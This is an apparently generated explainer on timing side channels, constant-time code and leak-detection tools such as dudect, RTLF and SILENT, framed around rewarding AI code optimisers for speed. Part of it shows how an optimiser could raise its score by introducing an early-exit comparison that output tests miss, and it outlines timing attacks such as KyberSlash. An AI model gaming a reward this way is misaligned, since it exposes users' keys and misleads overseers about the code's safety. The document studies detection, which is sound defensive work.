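# Timing-leak tests as part of the reward for AI code optimisers

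## Timing leaks, constant-time code and rewards for code optimisers

A program has a timing leak when its running time depends on secret data in a way that an observer could measure. The secret may be a password, a cryptographic key or another customer's text. An observer who never sees the secret needs only a clock and some way to make the program run. In *DALC-CT*, Njungle, Kayang and colleagues (2026) trace the first published attacks to Paul Kocher, who showed in 1996 that carefully timing one arithmetic step was enough to recover the secret keys of RSA and other cryptographic systems.

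Programmers defend against this with constant-time code, written so that its running time does not depend on secrets. Such code is often slower than the code it replaces. This matters more now that several research groups use AI systems to rewrite programs and reward the systems for making them faster. Such a system, called an optimiser, can earn reward by introducing a timing leak, and tests of the program's output will not catch it. Tools for finding timing leaks have existed for years, but it is still unclear whether they are accurate enough, and hard enough to fool, to be part of the reward.

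### The comparison that stops early

Suppose a server holds a secret and compares it, byte by byte, with whatever a visitor sends. The obvious way to write this in C is:

```c
int equal_early(const uint8_t *secret, const uint8_t *guess, size_t n)
{
    for (size_t k = 0; k < n; k++) {
        if (secret[k] != guess[k])
            return 0;              /* leaves at the first mismatch */
    }
    return 1;
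}
```

The function returns 0 as soon as two bytes differ, so it rejects a guess with a wrong first byte faster than one whose first three bytes are right.

Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) contain a worked attack on a function like this one, with an added check at the top that the two lengths match. In the example, the password is `oops`, each comparison takes one unit of time, and everything else takes none. The attacker sends `aaa` and measures 1 unit, because the length check fails. `aaaa` takes 2 units, so the password has four letters. `baaa`, `caaa` and the rest also take 2 units until `oaaa` takes 3, which reveals the first letter. The attacker keeps the `o` and repeats the process for each remaining position. Once the length is known, this takes at most 4 × 26 = 104 guesses, compared with up to 26⁴ = 456,976 without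 timing information.

The same attack works on a message authentication code, a short tag that proves a message is genuine because only the holder of a key can compute it. For a four-byte tag, the attacker needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses, instead of about 4.3 billion by brute force. The server then accepts the forged message, even though the attacker never learns the key. The gap widens with longer tags, because the number of guesses grows linearly with tag length in the timing attack but exponentially with brute force.

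Timing measurements are noisy, so an attacker repeats each guess many times and compares the averages. Researchers disagree about how small a timing difference this can detect. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) reports one estimate that differences below 100 nanoseconds are unexploitable and another that a difference of a single clock cycle can be detectable over a local network.

The flaw still appears in software. MITRE's *vLLM vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a case in vLLM, an engine that serves large language models to users. vLLM checked API keys (the passwords that client programs present) with a string comparison that took longer the more characters were correct. The entry gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. Version 0.11.0rc2 fixed the comparison.

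### The three rules of constant-time code

Arm (2020) teaches the discipline as a set of "golden rules":

1. No branch depends on secret data.
2. No memory address depends on secret data.
3. No variable-time instruction operates on secret data.

The early exit breaks the first rule. The second rule guards against spying through the cache, where processors keep recently used memory so that they can reach it faster. A spying program on the same machine can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has touched. Intel's example is AES, a standard cipher, which is usually implemented by looking up secret-dependent positions in a 256-byte table. The table spans four cache lines on most processors, so seeing which line the cipher touched gives 2 bits of information about a secret round key. Observing many encryptions this way may reveal the whole key. The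 standard example for the third rule is integer division, which on some processors takes longer when the numbers have more significant digits.

Code that obeys one rule can still break another. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a function that copies a slice out of an array, where the slice's starting position is secret. The simplest version checks at every step whether the current position lies inside the slice, so it branches on the secret. A second version replaces that branch with bit arithmetic, but it writes repeatedly to the first output cell until the slice begins and only then moves on, so the sequence of addresses reveals the starting position. It also computes a remainder, which may compile to a division. The final version obeys all three rules by combining every input cell with every output cell and using a mask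 to blank out the wrong pairs. For an array of 1,000 cells and a slice of 100, it takes 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for the first version.

The comparison is cheaper to repair:

```c
int equal_ct(const uint8_t *secret, const uint8_t *guess, size_t n)
{
    volatile uint8_t diff = 0;
    for (size_t k = 0; k < n; k++)
        diff |= secret[k] ^ guess[k];
    return diff == 0;
}
```

The operator `^` (exclusive or) gives zero exactly when two bytes are equal, and `|=` collects every difference into `diff`, so `diff` stays at zero only if all the bytes match. The loop always runs `n` times and reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the secret is, and its operations take the same time for all operands on ordinary processors. An attacker who times it learns nothing about which bytes were right and has to use brute force. The running time still reveals the length `n`, so Intel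 recommends padding both inputs to a fixed length or comparing their digests.

The keyword `volatile` restricts what the compiler may assume about a variable. Without it, a compiler can determine that `diff` stays nonzero once it becomes nonzero, and put the early exit back in. Intel reports that GCC, a widely used C compiler, does this. Intel treats such keywords only as hints and tells developers to check the compiled code on the platform where they intend to run it.

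Pornin (2025) concedes in *Constant-Time Code* that the name "constant-time" is misleading, because the running time of such code can vary, as long as the variation comes only from public data. For example, `equal_ct` takes twice as long on 32 bytes as on 16, which is acceptable because the length is public.

The three rules also amount to a leakage model, a list of what an analysis assumes an attacker can observe. Here the list consists of the branches taken, the addresses accessed and the operands of variable-time instructions. Hardware can leak in other ways. Dunsche and colleagues point to Spectre, an attack on instructions that a processor executes on a guess and then discards, and to Hertzbleed, which exploits changes in the processor's clock frequency. Code that obeys all three rules can be vulnerable to both.

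### How an optimiser earns its reward

An optimiser receives a program and returns a rewritten version, the candidate. A test harness compiles the candidate, runs it on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. If the outputs match, a timer measures how long the candidate takes on the target hardware, and that time is converted into a score. Training uses the score to adjust the model's weights so that the model writes high-scoring code more often. Search keeps the weights fixed and uses the score to choose which candidates to start from in the next round.

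Published reward formulas are short. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A kernel that fails to compile or gives a wrong output scores 0. A correct one scores σ(1 + s − 1.8), where s is the speedup (the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's) and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) adds 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for passing the numerical checks, and 0.375 × (log₂ s)² for speed, capped at 1.5 to limit the effect of noisy timings. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use the speedup itself as the reward.

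*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes using search to optimise cryptographic code. AlphaEvolve is Google's system for evolving programs with language models, and homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The evaluator rejected candidates that failed correctness tests or weakened the scheme's security parameters, then scored the rest by negative latency, so faster code scored higher. Within 24 hours, the search had made one central operation 2.5 times faster.

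In such a loop, no test of outputs can separate `equal_early` from `equal_ct`, because the two comparisons return the same answer for every pair of inputs. A proof that the candidate computes the same function as the original would not help either. Gorantala and colleagues suggest that an automatic check of functional equivalence could in principle reduce the human review that AlphaEvolve's output now gets, but such a check would approve the early exit. Ordinary human care does not reliably catch timing leaks either. Almeida and colleagues recount how Amazon's s2n, a library for encrypted connections, needed two patches against timing attacks soon after its release, the second for a weakness that the first had introduced. Extensive code review and testing had missed both problems.

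Timing does distinguish the two functions, but the leaky one gets the higher reward. A random guess at a 16-byte secret differs from it in the first byte 255 times out of 256, so on random guesses `equal_early` compares just over one byte on average, while `equal_ct` compares 16. Counting only byte comparisons, the speedup is nearly 16. With the constant-time version as the baseline, the reward rises from 0.55 to almost 1 under the formula of Tehrani and colleagues, and from 1.4 to the maximum of 2.9 under that of *AMDKernelVault*. The gain depends on which inputs the harness times. If every timed guess is correct, both functions compare all 16 bytes and the early exit does not raise the reward.

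Removing constant-time protection gives a less extreme speedup in modular exponentiation, the core operation in RSA. The simple method squares a running value for each bit of the private key and multiplies once more if the bit is 1. Intel counts this as an average of 1.5 multiplications per bit. The simplest constant-time version always does 3. An optimiser that turns the constant-time version back into the simple one doubles the speed but exposes the private key.

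Pornin regards this as a general tension, since data-dependent shortcuts are a primary source of performance in both compilers and processors. But it is only a tendency, and fast code does not always leak. In one of Intel's examples, a small C function compiles to a conditional branch with optimisation off and to branch-free code with it on. Some exponentiation methods process several key bits at a time, which recovers much of the lost speed while still following the same path for every key. A reward that treated speed alone as evidence of a leak would therefore reject good code.

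### Tools that look for leaks, and how they err

Statistical tests such as dudect run the code many times on two classes of input, for example one fixed secret and random secrets, and check whether the running times differ by more than chance would explain. Verifiers such as ct-verif analyse the program without timing it and try to prove that no secret can affect anything in the leakage model. Information-flow type systems, such as the one for the Jasmin programming language (*Constant-time programming*), label each variable public or secret and reject any program in which a secret reaches a branch condition or a memory address. Some tools fall between measurement and proof. One, by Njungle and colleagues, records the instructions a program executes for different secrets and compares the counts.

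All of these can err in both directions. A false alarm, or type-1 error, is a report of a leak in clean code, meaning code with no timing leak under the stated leakage model. Its rate is written α. A missed leak, or type-2 error, is a leaky candidate that passes the test, and its rate is β. The detection rate, or power, is the share of leaky candidates that the test catches, 1 − β. The user of a statistical test chooses α in advance, as the highest false-alarm rate they will tolerate. They can't choose β as directly because, as Dunsche and colleagues explain, the detection rate depends on the size of the leak and the number of measurements. A test that is nearly certain to catch a large leak can therefore be nearly useless against a small one.

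The share of reports that are correct depends on how many candidates leak, as well as on the two error rates. If 100 of 1,000 candidates leak, a test with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1 will on average report 90 of the leaky candidates and 45 of the 900 clean ones. A third of its reports are then false alarms, and 10 leaky candidates pass.

A type system has no sampling noise, but it still produces false alarms. Jasmin's checker, for example, rejects some secure programs. These errors do not average out over repeated checks, because the checker rejects the same program every time an optimiser submits it.

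### Which code has secrets to protect

Cryptographic code is the clearest case, and AI systems already work on it. In *Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design*, Liao, Adegbija and Lysecky (2026) had a language model design circuits for FALCON, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The resulting kernels were up to 2.6 times faster than those from a conventional design tool. They list fixed-latency execution among the constraints the circuits must meet. Gorantala and colleagues warn that a language model's errors may expose cryptographic code to side-channel attacks, which include timing attacks. They chose homomorphic encryption as a first case because the data there is encrypted.

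The second case is authentication code, such as the code that checks API keys in vLLM. A third is the cache of a language-model service. If the service reuses stored work from one customer's prompt for another's, a quick response can reveal that somebody else has sent similar text.

Secrets also pass through code that isn't usually considered cryptographic. Intel cites a study of well-known cryptographic libraries that found their routines for base64, a text encoding, were not constant-time, which let an attacker extract a server's private keys as the server loaded them.

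A leak test is irrelevant to much other code. Wei and colleagues drew their programs from competitive programming, where the inputs are test data and contain no secrets. A contest solution can safely exit its loops early, and forcing it to obey the three rules would slow it down and protect nobody. A leak test therefore needs a statement of which inputs are secret, which an ordinary speed benchmark does not supply. For the array-slice function, Almeida and colleagues write this statement as a contract with the caller, under which the addresses and lengths of the arrays may leak but the contents and the starting position may not.

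## Experiments with planted leaks: dudect, the t-test and RTLF

A statistical test requires someone to state which inputs are secret, but it needs no leakage model, so it can detect timing differences caused by the hardware that source-code analysis would miss. Its result depends on noise, the number of measurements and the inputs the tester picked. To measure how often such tests err, researchers plant leaks of known size in a program and count how many each tool catches.

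### How a timing test works

dudect, which Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede released in 2016, is a small C library that tests one piece of code at a time. Trail of Bits' *Dudect*, a guide by a security company, explains how to use it. The user writes two functions, one that prepares inputs and one that contains the code to time. A test then goes as follows:

1. The user chooses two input classes, usually one fixed value and a series of random ones.
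2. The tool prepares a batch of inputs in advance and picks the class of each at random, which interleaves the two classes. Without this, a change in the processor's clock frequency halfway through could make one class look slower than the other.
3. It runs the code once on each input and records how many clock cycles the run takes.
4. It discards some of the slowest runs, because an interruption by the operating system can add far more time than a leak does.
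5. It compares the running times of the two classes.

Anything that treats the classes differently can look like a leak. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) tests an encryption scheme on a small processor. Its tests therefore use the same preparation steps and memory addresses for both classes, and generate random numbers outside the timed region. Testers can reduce noise by reserving a processor core for the code under test. This shortens the test but does not change its false-alarm rate, according to *Timing analysis*, the manual of tlsfuzzer, a tool for testing encrypted connections.

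The usual way to compare the two classes is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between their means by an estimate of the noise in that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the mean running time of a class, s² is its variance and n is the number of measurements. The further t is from zero, the harder it is to explain the difference by chance. If the means differ by 50 cycles and the standard deviation is 1,000 cycles in both classes, t is about 3.5 with 10,000 measurements per class and about 7.1 with 40,000. Since t grows with the square root of the number of measurements, any real difference in means will eventually push it past any threshold.

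A common threshold for t is 4.5, in either direction. The microcontroller tests above use it, and so does *FreeSBee* (2026), which describes a compiler pipeline for constant-time code. In theory, clean code crosses that threshold by chance in about 7 of every million tests. dudect uses a threshold of ten. In the example with a difference of 50 cycles, t reaches 4.5 after about 16,000 measurements per class and ten after about 80,000.

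### dudect's 102 t-tests

Testers can't easily know in advance how many slow runs to discard. If they keep too many, a few huge outliers hide the leak, and if they discard too many, they may remove the leak as well. dudect avoids the choice by trying 100 cut-offs, as Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues (2024) describe in *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels*. dudect uses its first batch of measurements to set the cut-offs, which range from the fastest 6.7% of runs to the fastest 99.9%. It then runs a t-test on each of the 100 cropped data sets, one on all the measurements and one on their variance. It reports a leak only if at least one of these 102 tests has a statistic above ten and uses at least 10,000 measurements.

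dudect has no way of concluding that code is clean. As long as no statistic passes ten, it prints that the code is "maybe constant time" for the moment and carries on measuring, forever if nobody stops it. The sample script from Trail of Bits stops the test after five minutes and counts that as a pass. What such a pass is worth depends on how many measurements fit into five minutes, and slow code or a busy machine gets fewer of them. Anyone who puts dudect into a reward therefore has to treat the time limit as part of the test, since it determines how small a leak the test can catch.

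### RTLF's nine deciles

Dunsche, who also led the work on *SILENT*, and colleagues built RTLF (R-Time-Leak-Finder), which lets the user set the maximum false-alarm rate, α, directly. RTLF compares deciles instead of means. The first decile is the running time that 10% of the measurements fall below, the second is the time that 20% fall below, and so on up to 90%.

Two sets of measurements of the same code will have slightly different deciles, so RTLF needs a tolerance for each one. It estimates the tolerances with a bootstrap, a method that simulates noise by resampling the data:

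1. From the n measurements of one class, it draws two new sets of n measurements at random.
2. It records how far apart the two sets are at each decile. Both sets come from the same class, so any difference is noise.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times, then does the same for the other class.
4. For each decile, it discards the largest α/9 of the simulated differences and keeps the next largest. It does this separately for each class and uses the larger of the two values as the tolerance.

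RTLF reports a leak if the two classes differ by more than the tolerance at any decile. It divides α equally among the nine deciles, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With α = 0.09, each decile has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 9%. The real rate will often be lower, because the deciles tend to be correlated and because RTLF always uses the larger tolerance.

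A very small α needs more resampling. At α = 0.009, only ten of the 10,000 simulated differences lie above the tolerance, and the estimate becomes less accurate as that number shrinks. This would matter for an optimiser that submits thousands of candidates, because every submission is another chance for an error.

### What the tools caught

Dunsche and colleagues wrote a small server program and timed it from a client on the same computer, an Intel i7-6700 desktop. The client sent the server the class to simulate, and the server ran the number of no-ops set for that class. No-ops are instructions that only take up time. In most of the tests, one class ran 5,120 of them.

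Three of the planted leaks slowed every run of one class by 250, 50 or 45 no-ops (about 5%, 1% and 0.9%). The other two did not change the average number of no-ops. In the "same mean" leak, one class always ran 10,240 no-ops, while the other ran either 2,560 or 17,920 with equal probability. In the "tail" leak, 80% of the runs in the second class matched the first class, 5% were 128 no-ops shorter, 10% were 32 longer and 5% were 64 longer.

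The researchers ran each tool 1,000 times on each leak. They set α to 0.09 for RTLF and for a t-test without cropping; dudect has no such setting. They also included Mona, an older tool that looks for a range of percentiles where the two classes do not overlap. The table gives the share of runs in which each tool reported the leak.

| Planted leak | Measurements per class | RTLF | dudect | Mona | t-test |
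| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% shift | 30,000 | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 14.2% |
| 5% shift | 500,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 1% shift | 30,000 | 22.6% | 0.2% | 25.6% | 43.8% |
| 1% shift | 500,000 | 97.5% | 50.9% | 33.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.9% shift | 30,000 | 22.1% | 0% | 23.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.9% shift | 500,000 | 93.5% | 21.2% | 12% | 45.3% |
| Same mean | 30,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.9% |
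| Same mean | 500,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Tail | 30,000 | 59.1% | 0% | 68.3% | 40.9% |
| Tail | 500,000 | 100% | 98.3% | 95% | 55.9% |

With 30,000 measurements, RTLF and dudect both caught a 5% shift almost every time. When the shift was 1%, dudect caught 0.2% of the leaks and RTLF 22.6%, so a gate built on either tool would have let most of them through. With 500,000 measurements, dudect caught about half of the 1% shifts and RTLF nearly all.

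These leaks are small. Even if each no-op took a full clock cycle, 50 of them would add only about 15 nanoseconds on this 3.4 GHz processor. Dunsche and colleagues regard differences above 100 nanoseconds as likely to be exploitable over a local network, though they still count smaller ones as leaks. Detecting leaks this small takes many measurements. With 500,000 per class, a test takes ten seconds for a function that runs in 10 microseconds and almost 17 minutes for one that runs in a millisecond.

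The t-test column is hard to interpret as a detection rate because many of the reports were probably noise. At 30,000 measurements, the t-test reported the 0.9% shift more than three times as often as the 5% shift, and it reported the 1% shift less often with more data.

### What the tools reported in clean code

To measure false alarms, the researchers gave both classes the same workload of 25,600 no-ops and ten calls to a random-number function. dudect raised no false alarms at any sample size. RTLF raised them in 5.9% to 9.4% of runs with 15,000 to 30,000 measurements, and in 2.7% with 500,000. The 9.4% rate is consistent with the 9% limit, since 1,000 runs leave an uncertainty of about one percentage point. Mona's false-alarm rate fell from 40.8% at 15,000 measurements to zero at 500,000.

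The plain t-test raised false alarms in about 30% of runs at sample sizes up to 30,000, more than three times the intended rate. The rate fell to 8.8% at 500,000. But the 30% comes from this one workload. When the researchers compared each planted leak's second class with itself, at 30,000 measurements, the t-test's false-alarm rate was between 8.4% and 10.8%, close to the intended 9% (α = 0.09). RTLF's rate was between 3.4% and 4.3%, and dudect again raised no false alarms.

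An α of 0.09 corresponds to a threshold of about 1.7 for t, far below the usual 4.5. If the false-alarm rate on the bad workload was 30% only because t was more spread out than the theory predicts, the spread was about 1.65 times too large. A threshold of 4.5 would then have given false alarms in roughly 0.7% of tests, which is far below 30% but about a thousand times the predicted 7 in a million. Even then, t would not have reached a threshold of ten, which is consistent with dudect's lack of false alarms.

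Both of dudect's results come from its high threshold, which prevents false alarms from noise that the theory does not account for but also causes the test to miss small leaks. As part of a reward, dudect would almost never penalise an optimiser for leak-free code, though zero false alarms in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.3%.

### Leaks that affect only some runs

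A leak can affect only a small share of runs, for example when certain secrets trigger a rare slow path. A test of means is weak against such leaks. If 5% of runs take 64 instructions longer, the mean rises by only 3.2 instructions. t is then 20 times smaller than for a leak that slows every run by 64 instructions, so the test needs about 400 times as many measurements to reach the same threshold. In *SILENT*, Dunsche and colleagues likewise note that a shift across the whole distribution typically takes fewer measurements to detect. Outliers weaken the test further by inflating the variance in the denominator of t. tlsfuzzer calculates a t-test but doesn't use it to decide whether a server has failed, because timings rarely follow a normal distribution and outliers distort the result.

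In the planted tail leak, the shorter runs exactly cancel out the longer ones, so the mean number of no-ops does not differ between the classes. RTLF can still catch the leak because the longer runs make up the slowest 15% of their class. They therefore include the 90% decile, which moves up by 32 no-ops.

dudect catches it too, given enough data, because cropping turns a difference in shape into a difference in means. Once the slowest runs are gone, the unusually fast ones have nothing to cancel them out. With 500,000 measurements, this was enough for dudect to report the tail leak in 98.3% of runs. In the "same mean" leak, cropping removes the 17,920-no-op runs and leaves a very large gap between the classes, and the test on the variance would pick up the difference as well.

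RTLF can miss a leak that affects only the slowest 5% of runs, because the leak lies entirely above the 90% decile and hardly moves any of the nine values that RTLF compares. dudect's widest data sets keep 99.9% of the runs, so they would include it. *A Statistical Side-Channel Risk Model for Timing Variability in Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Mainali and Ghimire, 2025) uses several measures at once on simulated timings. It combines Welch's t with measures of the whole distribution, such as the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so its threshold has to be stricter.

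### Leaks in real TLS libraries

No-ops on one desktop are a simple target, so Dunsche and colleagues also tested 823 versions of eleven libraries for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. They looked for vulnerabilities to three known attacks that exploit how a server handles malformed messages. Encrypted messages often contain padding, filler bytes in a prescribed format. If an attacker can tell from how long a server takes to reject a message whether the decrypted padding was valid, they can send many altered messages and gradually work out the contents of a recorded one. The researchers compared 17 pairs of differently malformed messages, using the two messages in each pair as the input classes, and collected 200,000 measurements per message.

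Nobody knows every leak in these libraries, so the study cannot give a detection rate. But OpenSSL has a documented history of fixes, and RTLF's results largely match it, with large timing differences disappearing in the versions where the developers patched them. In one release branch, RTLF kept reporting small differences after a patch. The researchers read the code and found that the developers had knowingly left in a conditional that depended on the padding. The differences appeared only between messages that passed the padding check and messages that failed it, which is strong evidence that the tool had found a real leak.

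dudect did worse on the same data than the planted leaks might suggest. With 30,000 measurements, it found only a leak that OpenSSL had fixed in 2003 and missed other known ones, including some larger than 100 nanoseconds. With 200,000 it found most of the leaks for one of the three attacks but was unreliable on the other two. A server's response time includes much more than the leaky function, and the researchers had deliberately left the machines untuned. An optimiser's test harness can time the function on its own, which should make the same leak easier to detect.

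For the newest version of each library, the researchers raised the number of measurements to 500,000 and set α to 0.009. They found eight suspected leaks and traced seven to specific places in the code. MatrixSSL's padding check returned from several points, the same flaw as in `equal_early`. GnuTLS checked the padding in constant time but then branched on the result.

The researchers suspected two false alarms, one in MatrixSSL and one in mbedTLS, because they found no cause in the code and the difference did not reappear when they measured again. Twelve library versions with up to 17 pairs each make about 200 comparisons, so a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would produce just under two. RTLF also missed leaks. In MatrixSSL alone, it failed to report four pairs of messages for one attack, although the messages in each pair visibly take different paths through the code.

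### How input classes hide leaks and create false ones

In the experiment with no-ops, the researchers knew where the leak was and built the two input classes around it. A tester who doesn't know where the leak is can miss even a large one. Suppose a tester runs `equal_early` with a 16-byte secret, keeps the guess constant, and times one fixed secret against random secrets. If the fixed secret differs from the guess in the first byte, `equal_early` compares one byte for the fixed class and an average of 1.004 for the random class. If the fixed secret equals the guess, the averages are 16 and 1.004, a difference about 3,800 times larger. The number of measurements needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so with the same noise, the first choice of fixed secret needs nearly 15 million times as many measurements to reveal the leak.

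The same thing can happen with cryptographic keys. If running time depends on some property of the key, a fixed key picked at random will usually take about as long as the average random key, so the test will show little difference. Two fixed keys that differ in that property are easier to tell apart. Cifci, Donder and Cifci (2026), in *MCSI*, describe a key exchange whose running time depends on the sum of the absolute values in the private key. With 200 timings, they could distinguish two keys whose sums differed by 5 out of 370.

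*FreeSBee* deals with this by repeating the test with several fixed inputs, because some reveal a leak sooner than others. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a device for generating random numbers and signatures, adds a positive control to its test suite, a comparison that deliberately stops at the first differing byte. If the suite cannot catch that leak, a pass on the other functions means little. An optimiser's harness can include such a control too, but it only shows that the test works for leaks that resemble the control. Dunsche and colleagues, for instance, missed a recent OpenSSL vulnerability because it showed up only in messages with many leading zero bytes, and they had not included any.

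The choice of input classes can also produce false alarms. In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) ran dudect and RTLF on signature schemes submitted to a US standards competition. They decided against comparing a fixed private key with random ones because changing the private key also changes the public key, and running time may legitimately depend on the public key. Some schemes also use rejection sampling, drawing values until one fits, so the number of attempts varies from key to key. A fixed-versus-random test would report a leak in such code even though an attacker usually learns nothing useful.

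Instead, they generated random private keys and sorted them into classes by the value of a single bit at the beginning, middle or end of the expanded key. Each test used about 210,000 measurements, and across all schemes RTLF raised 64 alerts and dudect raised 19. They had set RTLF's α to 0.09, so some of its additional alerts are probably false alarms, but they could not check which, because neither tool shows where in the code a leak is. A pass covers only the chosen bits. Testing every bit would require many more tests, and correcting for their number would make each one less likely to catch a leak.

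More measurements reduce errors from noise, but not errors from badly chosen classes. If running time depends on the public key and the public key differs between the classes, the timing difference is real but comes from public data, and a larger sample makes the false alarm more likely.

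## Correlated measurements, negligible leaks and sample size: SILENT and tacet

More measurements reduce errors from noise only if the test estimates the noise correctly. Most timing tests assume that each measurement is independent of the ones before it, which is often untrue on real machines. Users also have to decide how small a leak must be before they can ignore it, and how many measurements they need. SILENT and tacet are two recent tools that try to address all three problems.

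### Why successive timings are correlated

Running a function leaves data in the cache, which can speed up the next run, and draws power, which can change the processor's clock frequency. Slow runs therefore tend to come in clusters.

In *SILENT*, Dunsche and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that reserves 32 megabytes of memory and repeatedly reads 512 kilobytes of it. When the program always read the first 512 kilobytes, their average estimate of how long measurements stayed dependent was about 29. When it read a random part of the memory each time, the average rose to 132, because the running time then depended on whether an earlier run had touched the same memory pages. The program had no secrets, so the correlation came only from the machine.

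Positive correlation causes false alarms because 10,000 correlated measurements contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. Suppose each measurement has a correlation of φ with the one before it, and the two input classes vary independently of each other. In the simplest such model, the true variance of a class's mean is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times the s²/n that Welch's t-test uses. With φ = 0.9 this ratio is 19, so the standard deviation of t is about 4.4 times what the test assumes. On code with no leak, a t-test with α = 0.1 would raise a false alarm in about 71% of runs. A threshold of 4.5 would give false alarms in 30% of runs, and a threshold of ten in about 2%. Collecting more data would not lower these rates, because the ratio doesn't depend on n.

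Dunsche and colleagues simulated data of this kind, with 10,000 measurements in each data set and φ between −0.9 and 0.9. With positive correlation, the t-test, tlsfuzzer and RTLF all raised far too many false alarms. dudect was less affected because of its high threshold. With negative correlation, the tools overestimated the noise and raised fewer false alarms than intended.

On real machines, dudect's random interleaving of the two classes should reduce the problem, because slow changes then mostly cancel out.

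### A threshold for negligible leaks

Even with independent measurements, a test will eventually report any real difference, however small. The difference may be too small for an attacker to use, or it may come from a slight bias in the test harness. SILENT therefore lets the user set a negligible-leak threshold, Δ, and tries to report only differences larger than that. Its two hypotheses are:

H₀: max |q_k(X) − q_k(Y)| ≤ Δ

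H₁: max |q_k(X) − q_k(Y)| > Δ

Here q_k(X) and q_k(Y) are the same quantile of the running times in the two classes, for example the median. The maximum is over all the quantiles the user wants to compare. SILENT reports a leak only if the data are strong enough to reject H₀.

Dunsche and colleagues show that a simpler approach, running an ordinary test and ignoring any report where the measured difference is below Δ, does not control false alarms. If the true difference is exactly Δ, the measured difference will be above Δ about half the time. With enough data the ordinary test will also be significant, so the combined procedure reports a leak in about 50% of runs, whatever α the user chose.

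For a difference in means, the correct rule is to report a leak only if

(|d| − Δ) / SE > z₁₋α

where d is the measured difference, SE is its standard error and z₁₋α is a quantile of the normal distribution. With α = 0.1, z₁₋α is 1.28, so the measured difference has to exceed Δ by 1.28 standard errors.

The right value of Δ depends on the attacker. OpenSSL, for example, excludes attacks that require running code on the same machine from its threat model, so its developers can tolerate differences that would be dangerous on a shared server.

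### KyberSlash: how an attacker used a 20-cycle difference

In *KyberSlash*, Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues (2025) describe two timing leaks in Kyber, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its official C code divided secret numbers by the constant 3,329, although none of its branches or memory addresses depended on secrets. Compilers often replace such a division with a multiplication, which is faster and usually takes the same time for all inputs. But the compiler GCC generally keeps the division when it is set to make the program as small as possible.

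The researchers tested the first leak on a Raspberry Pi 2, which has a 900 MHz processor. The division took 20 cycles longer when the number being divided was at least 3,329. That is about 22 nanoseconds, well below the 100 nanoseconds that some researchers consider necessary for an attack over a local network.

To exploit this, the attacker sends the program specially constructed messages to decrypt. In one example, an intermediate value equals 208 − 72s, where s is a secret part of the key and lies between −3 and 3. If s is 3, the result is −8, which wraps around to 3,321 and causes a slow division. For every other value of s, the result is between 64 and 424 and the division is fast. The attacker can therefore tell whether s is 3 by timing the decryption. Changing the 72 tests for other values of s, and changing the message's layout targets other parts of the key.

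The attacking program ran as a separate process on the same processor and had to average out a lot of noise. It recovered the full key in all ten experiments, taking between two and about three and a half hours. It needed at most 1,835,008 decryptions. An earlier version, which read the computer's clock differently, succeeded in only two out of three.

The second leak affected a later step, and Bernstein and colleagues exploited it on a simpler microcontroller. When the device timed itself, the measurements had no noise, and 6,144 decryptions were enough to recover a key in about four minutes. The attack also worked when a separate device sent the messages and did the timing. A gate that set Δ at 100 nanoseconds would have ignored the difference on the Raspberry Pi, even though an attacker on the same machine could use it to recover the key.

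### How SILENT tests for a leak

SILENT uses a bootstrap, as RTLF does, but it resamples blocks of measurements instead of individual ones:

1. It estimates how many measurements the dependence lasts for. Call this number m.
2. It draws random blocks of m consecutive measurements, taking the same positions from both classes, until it has about as many measurements as the original data. Each block keeps the correlation between its measurements.
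3. It compares the two classes at each quantile and records how far the difference has moved from the one in the original data. Repeating this, 1,000 times in the simulations, gives a standard error for each quantile.
4. It drops quantiles that are much noisier than the rest, and quantiles whose measured difference is clearly below Δ.
5. For each remaining quantile, it subtracts Δ from the measured difference and divides by the standard error. It reports a leak if the largest result exceeds a cut-off, which it calculates from the resampled data and α.

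Because the cut-off applies to the largest result, SILENT doesn't have to divide α among the quantiles as RTLF does. Dropping quantiles that are far below Δ also makes it easier to detect a leak in the others. But SILENT could miss a leak that appears only in a very noisy tail if it drops the quantiles there in step 4.

Dunsche and colleagues prove that, as the number of measurements grows, the false-alarm rate does not exceed α if every compared quantile differs by at most Δ, and falls towards zero if every difference is strictly below Δ. If any compared quantile differs by more than Δ, the detection rate approaches 100%.

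The proof assumes that measurements far enough apart are independent and that the system stays stable during the test. A busy network or another program starting halfway through can break the second assumption. The guarantees also hold only as the number of measurements grows towards infinity, so the user cannot work out from them how many are enough. In the simulations, SILENT kept false alarms under control with as few as 1,000 measurements, but it was worse at detecting leaks when the measurements had a strong positive correlation.

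### The mbedTLS alarm

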